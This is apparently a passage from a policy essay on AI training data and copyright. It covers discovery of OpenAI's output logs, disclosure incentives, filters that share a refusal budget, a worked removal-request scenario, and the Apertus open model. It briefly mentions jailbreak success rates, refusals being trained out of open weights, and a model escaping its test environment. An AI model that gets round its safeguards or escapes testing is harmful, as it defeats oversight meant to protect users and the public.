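Better filters also don't change the outputs a model has already produced. In the New York Times case, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it had a filter against reciting copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). If, for example, 1 in 100,000 of those logs contained a recited passage, the plaintiffs would have 880 examples.

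To show that its countermeasures are effective, a provider has to measure how often its model recites training data and how often the filter fails. A plaintiff's lawyer would want the same measurements, so a cautious legal department may prefer that engineers not take them. The provider would then have no such evidence to show a judge. Szpunar's test still gives providers a reason to take the measurements.

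### Disclosure and the claims it invites

A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of at most €300 million for an inadequate training-data summary. Copyright claims over 100,000 books would cost roughly as much at the rate of about $3,000 per book that Anthropic agreed to pay. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic paid for pirated copies and a provider may owe nothing for training on lawfully accessible text. But a vague summary is also unlikely to draw the maximum fine. A provider that expects many claims may well decide that a vague summary would cost it less than a detailed one.

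When providers don't disclose their training sources, authors lack the evidence to bring a claim, and the law stays unsettled for longer. In Like Company's case against Google, the EU's Court of Justice may not rule on training at all, for lack of proof that Google trained on the company's articles. Providers that don't know whether they used a source lawfully then have another reason not to disclose it.

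Even a court with the power to order disclosure can struggle to get it. In July 2026 The New York Times, the Daily News and other newspapers asked a federal judge to penalise OpenAI. They accuse it of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The newspapers rely on recent testimony by an OpenAI employee that they say contradicts the company's earlier statements, according to Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false" and says it is protecting its users' privacy.

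Whoever is right, the two sides have spent a long time arguing about whether a search was possible. An out-of-court body that could only make requests would probably get less.

Providers keep their data secret because they fear lawsuits and because they don't want competitors to see it. But disclosure can also prevent legal claims. An author who can see that a provider never crawled her site has no reason to complain about the crawler, and a provider that respected every opt-out could use a detailed list of its sources in its defence. Providers that took material they shouldn't have, or that can't tell whether they did, have the strongest incentive to stay vague.

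### Duties to delete and duties to keep

A provider may have to delete data because a user asks it to, because a settlement requires it, or because the text and data mining exception no longer allows it to keep a copy. But it may also have to keep the same data because someone has sued. OpenAI faced this conflict in 2025 over its users' ChatGPT conversations.

The newspapers suing OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as possible evidence that it had reproduced their articles. In January 2025 they complained to Magistrate Judge Ona Wang that OpenAI was deleting logs, and alleged that it had deleted a significant portion of those from its Free, Plus and Pro services since 27 December 2023. On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered the company to preserve and set apart, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had asked it to delete.

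Two days later, OpenAI asked Judge Wang to reconsider, arguing that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little, and that saving them all was out of proportion to the needs of the case. She refused the next day (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). She had earlier described a hypothetical user who gets around the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. If such users exist, the deleted conversations differ from the ones OpenAI kept.

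A simple calculation shows why billions of other conversations wouldn't solve this. Suppose users delete 10% of conversations, and 5 in 100,000 of these contain a copied article, compared with 1 in 100,000 of the rest. The true rate is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 in 100,000

but a sample of the surviving logs gives a rate of about 1 in 100,000, however large the sample is. Wang didn't find that the logs differed in this way. She found that OpenAI hadn't addressed the possibility, and invited both sides to propose limits on the order or a way to check.

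In June OpenAI took its objection to the district judge. In its filing, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), the company calls the order sweeping and unprecedented, and argues that it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people without evidence that it was necessary.

The two sides eventually negotiated an end to OpenAI's duty to save new logs. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended that duty as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also still had to save new logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed web domains, many of them apparently news sites, wherever the users were.

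The stipulation does not explain the European exception, but European data protection law is a likely reason. The compromise seems sensible, and the two sides could probably have reached a similar one in May. Instead, for more than four months, a copyright dispute overrode the deletion choices of people who were not involved in it.

The same conflict can arise over training data. If one author wants a provider to delete her novel and another is suing over the dataset that contains it, the provider can't satisfy both by just deleting or keeping the file. It can remove the novel from the data its engineers use, lock away a copy for the court, and set a date to destroy that copy. This would meet most of what the first author wants, since she objects to training, not storage. Lawmakers would still have to say that the text and data mining exception allows such storage.

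### Filters that share a budget

One system can do much of the filtering for both safety and copyright. Software that scans every training document for dangerous biology can check for opt-outs and personal data in the same pass, and an output filter can look for both toxin recipes and pages of novels. With separate systems, a provider would have to store, read and maintain everything twice.

But sharing also means that tightening one filter can force the provider to loosen the other. Users don't care which filter wrongly refused their request, so the provider has to limit the total. Suppose a provider with 100 million daily requests decides to accept at most 400,000 wrongful refusals a day. If the weapons and hacking filters already cause 350,000, the copyright filter can cause at most 50,000, or 0.05% of requests. If a new jailbreak then forces the provider to tighten the safety filters,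 and this causes another 30,000 wrongful refusals, the provider has to loosen the copyright filter until it causes only 20,000. The copyright filter would then miss more recitations, which could increase the provider's liability under Szpunar's test.

Staff are limited in the same way, so an urgent safety problem can draw people away from other work. Before launching Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic moved people from other teams to its cyber safeguards, though not necessarily people who had worked on copyright.

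Compute is probably the smallest of these obstacles, because data filters and modern screening classifiers need little of it when the model is large. A provider short of money can more easily buy a cheaper classifier than find another specialist or persuade users to accept more refusals.

### Disputes that outlast the model

Like Company's complaint covers Gemini answers from between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Mondaq's *First ever CJEU case on generative AI and copyright* (2025) reported that the Court of Justice wasn't expected to rule until 2027, and the Hungarian court must then apply the ruling to the facts. By January 2027, three and a half years will have passed since the earliest disputed answer, enough time for a provider that releases a new model every six months to release seven.

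A court can still award damages for what an old model did, but an order to change that model achieves little once the provider has retired it. The evidence also gets harder to check. The provider can easily keep the parameters, since 70 billion of them at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap drive. But it would also need the filters, instructions and search results from that time to repeat an old conversation faithfully. The web pages that Gemini looked up in 2023 may have changed or disappeared.

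Open-weight models have the opposite problem, because their providers can never fully retire them. An author may win her case over a model that its provider replaced years ago but that thousands of people still run.

An out-of-court body could reach a finding soon enough to keep a book out of the next training run. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, well within a six-month release cycle.

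### One removal request, from receipt to decision

Suppose a novelist writes on 1 March to a European provider that runs a closed chatbot on a 70-billion-parameter model. She attaches proof that she wrote a novel and a screenshot of the chatbot reproducing two paragraphs from it. She asks whether the provider trained on the book, and demands that it delete the book from its data and its model.

The copyright contact passes the screenshot to an engineer, who gets the same passage in 3 of 100 attempts. By 5 March the engineer has added the novel to the output filter. The safety screens already account for most of the refusals that the product managers will tolerate, so the filter blocks only matches of more than 60 words. It stops the two paragraphs but misses short passages and translations.

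The search of the training data takes until 20 March. It turns up 14 extracts on forums and review sites but no complete copy. The provider deleted one of its older datasets after training, because the law limits how long it may keep such copies. Nobody can now rule out that this dataset contained the whole book.

A lawyer then has to judge whether the provider did anything wrong. The author had an opt-out on her own website, but the forums had none. A court in Munich might treat the recited paragraphs as a copy inside the model, while a court in London might not. The lawyer advises the staff to leave the 14 extracts out of the letter to the author, because a group of publishers is preparing a claim and could use it.

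The engineers can't even delete the extracts, because a newspaper has sued over the same dataset and the provider has to keep it intact. Instead, they exclude the extracts from future training and move them to locked storage.

The provider could still change the model itself. Retraining it would cost about $9 million. Approximate unlearning would cost far less, but it changes the parameters, so the provider would have to repeat at least some of its safety tests. The people who run those tests are busy with a new jailbreak. The managers decide against both options.

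On 30 April the provider writes politely to the author that it has added a filter, will exclude any copies it identifies from future training, and can't confirm whether its earlier data contained her book. She has no independent body that could order a search of that data, and suing over one novel could cost her far more than she would win. In September the provider replaces the model with one trained further from the same base. The new model may still have memorised the passage, but her screenshot shows only what the old one did.

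Nobody at this provider behaved outrageously. A complete index of the training data would have answered her question in March. The lawyer would have had less reason to object if the law protected honest replies from being used as admissions, but neither change would have removed the book from the current model.

### Apertus

The developers of Apertus, an open model, tried to avoid several of these problems before training began. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained both versions on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. According to *Apertus*, training the larger version took 6.74 × 10^24 operations, about two-thirds of the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

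The developers applied opt-outs retroactively. They took the million English domains and the million domains in other languages that contributed the most text to their sources, and fetched every robots.txt file they could reach in January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, they removed its blocked content from all their data going back to 2013, even if the site had allowed crawling at the time. They lost about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of their multilingual ones.

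The method does more for site owners than a check at the time of crawling would. It still misses opt-outs written only in a site's terms, and an author's small website may not rank among the top million. The developers also kept text from sites whose robots.txt file was unavailable.

The same pipeline replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and dropped the most toxic 5% of documents in each of nine languages. The goldfish loss skipped about 2% of the tokens in training. The team published the scripts that recreate the training data and intermediate versions of the model, so outsiders can check its claims about sources. This gives a dispute body more to search than any other approach described here.

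The table compares the larger model, after assistant training, with three others from the same evaluation. OLMo 2 is also fully open, while Llama and Qwen are open-weight models whose developers haven't released their training data. The scores are averages over several benchmarks, except in the last row, which gives the share of attempts that got the model to behave harmfully.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
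|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 63.4 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Coding and mathematics | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| Reasoning and following instructions | 61.8 | 75.1 | 83.8 | 79.4 |
| Cultural knowledge | 61.5 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| Harmful behaviour (lower is better) | 31.9% | 22.5% | 38.8% | 10.6% |

Apertus is clearly weaker at coding, mathematics and reasoning, but respecting opt-outs explains at most part of this. The developers point out that most of the other models had extra reinforcement learning that Apertus hadn't yet had, and which is known to help with mathematics and code. They also suspect that they set the larger model's learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) too low. OLMo 2 did better in most categories with fewer than half the parameters, so openness alone can't explain the gap either. Measuring the effect of compliance on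 performance would require training a second Apertus on the unfiltered data, which nobody has done.

The safety result reflects the developers' decision not to try to make Apertus resist jailbreaks, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train its refusals away. They put their effort into the training data and left other protections to whoever runs the model. This division of work is defensible, but it means a model designed to respect authors' rights can still be fairly easy to misuse.

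Later assessments of Apertus are mixed. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads and at least 70 known deployments. The canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate administrative documents, some of them confidential. But a specialist at Artificialy, a company that uses Apertus extensively, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best US models at launch. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested it for answering citizens' questions, hasn't used it in client projects. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), project lead Imanol Schlag says the aim is to provide trustworthy AI that organisations can build on, not to compete with private companies' frontier models.

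The developers have also become more careful about how they describe Apertus's legal status. In June 2026, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* page advertised the model as "Compliant at Scale" and built to meet the AI Act's requirements. By November, the initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* page used "Responsible at Scale" instead and no longer mentioned the Act in that passage. The initiative may have wanted a broader message, but "responsible" is also easier to defend than "compliant" while copyright law is so unsettled.

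A novelist who found her book in Apertus would get a clearer answer than the invented novelist did, though perhaps not a better remedy. Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B* page directs removal requests to the dataset owners or the team itself, and says there is currently no output filter. For data protection requests, the team promises to update its data filters and release new parameters at least twice a year, and it urges users to download them every six months. But version 1.5 was made by training the original version further, on 2 trillion extra tokens for the larger model. Filtering a text out of those extra tokens can't undo what the model learned from it in the first 15 trillion.

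### Should regulators handle the duties together?

The AI Office has good reasons to supervise copyright and systemic risk separately, despite their many connections. The two sets of duties rest on different articles of the Act, and a provider below the compute threshold, such as the Swiss AI Initiative, normally has only the copyright duties. Such a provider would gain nothing from a procedure designed for both.

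Safety and copyright cases also require different expertise. A chemist can judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a nerve agent, but not whether a sentence in a website's terms counts as a copyright opt-out. The AI Office may have to act within days if a model escapes its test environment, whereas Like Company's copyright case has taken years. A novelist can be compensated later, but there is no comparable remedy for someone who dies in an attack. Combining the cases might also tempt a provider to offer concessions on copyright in return for leniency on safety.

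These arguments are convincing for decisions but weaker for records and changes to models, where one authority's order can interfere with another's. If the Commission withdraws a dangerous model, authors who are suing over it may still need it as evidence, so the provider should store it securely rather than destroy it. If a court orders a provider to make a model unlearn a book, the provider needs time to repeat the safety tests before it releases the altered version. The AI Office could settle both points in a few pages of guidance on what providers must store, how long they must store it and who may see it, without requiring its chemists to work on copyright.
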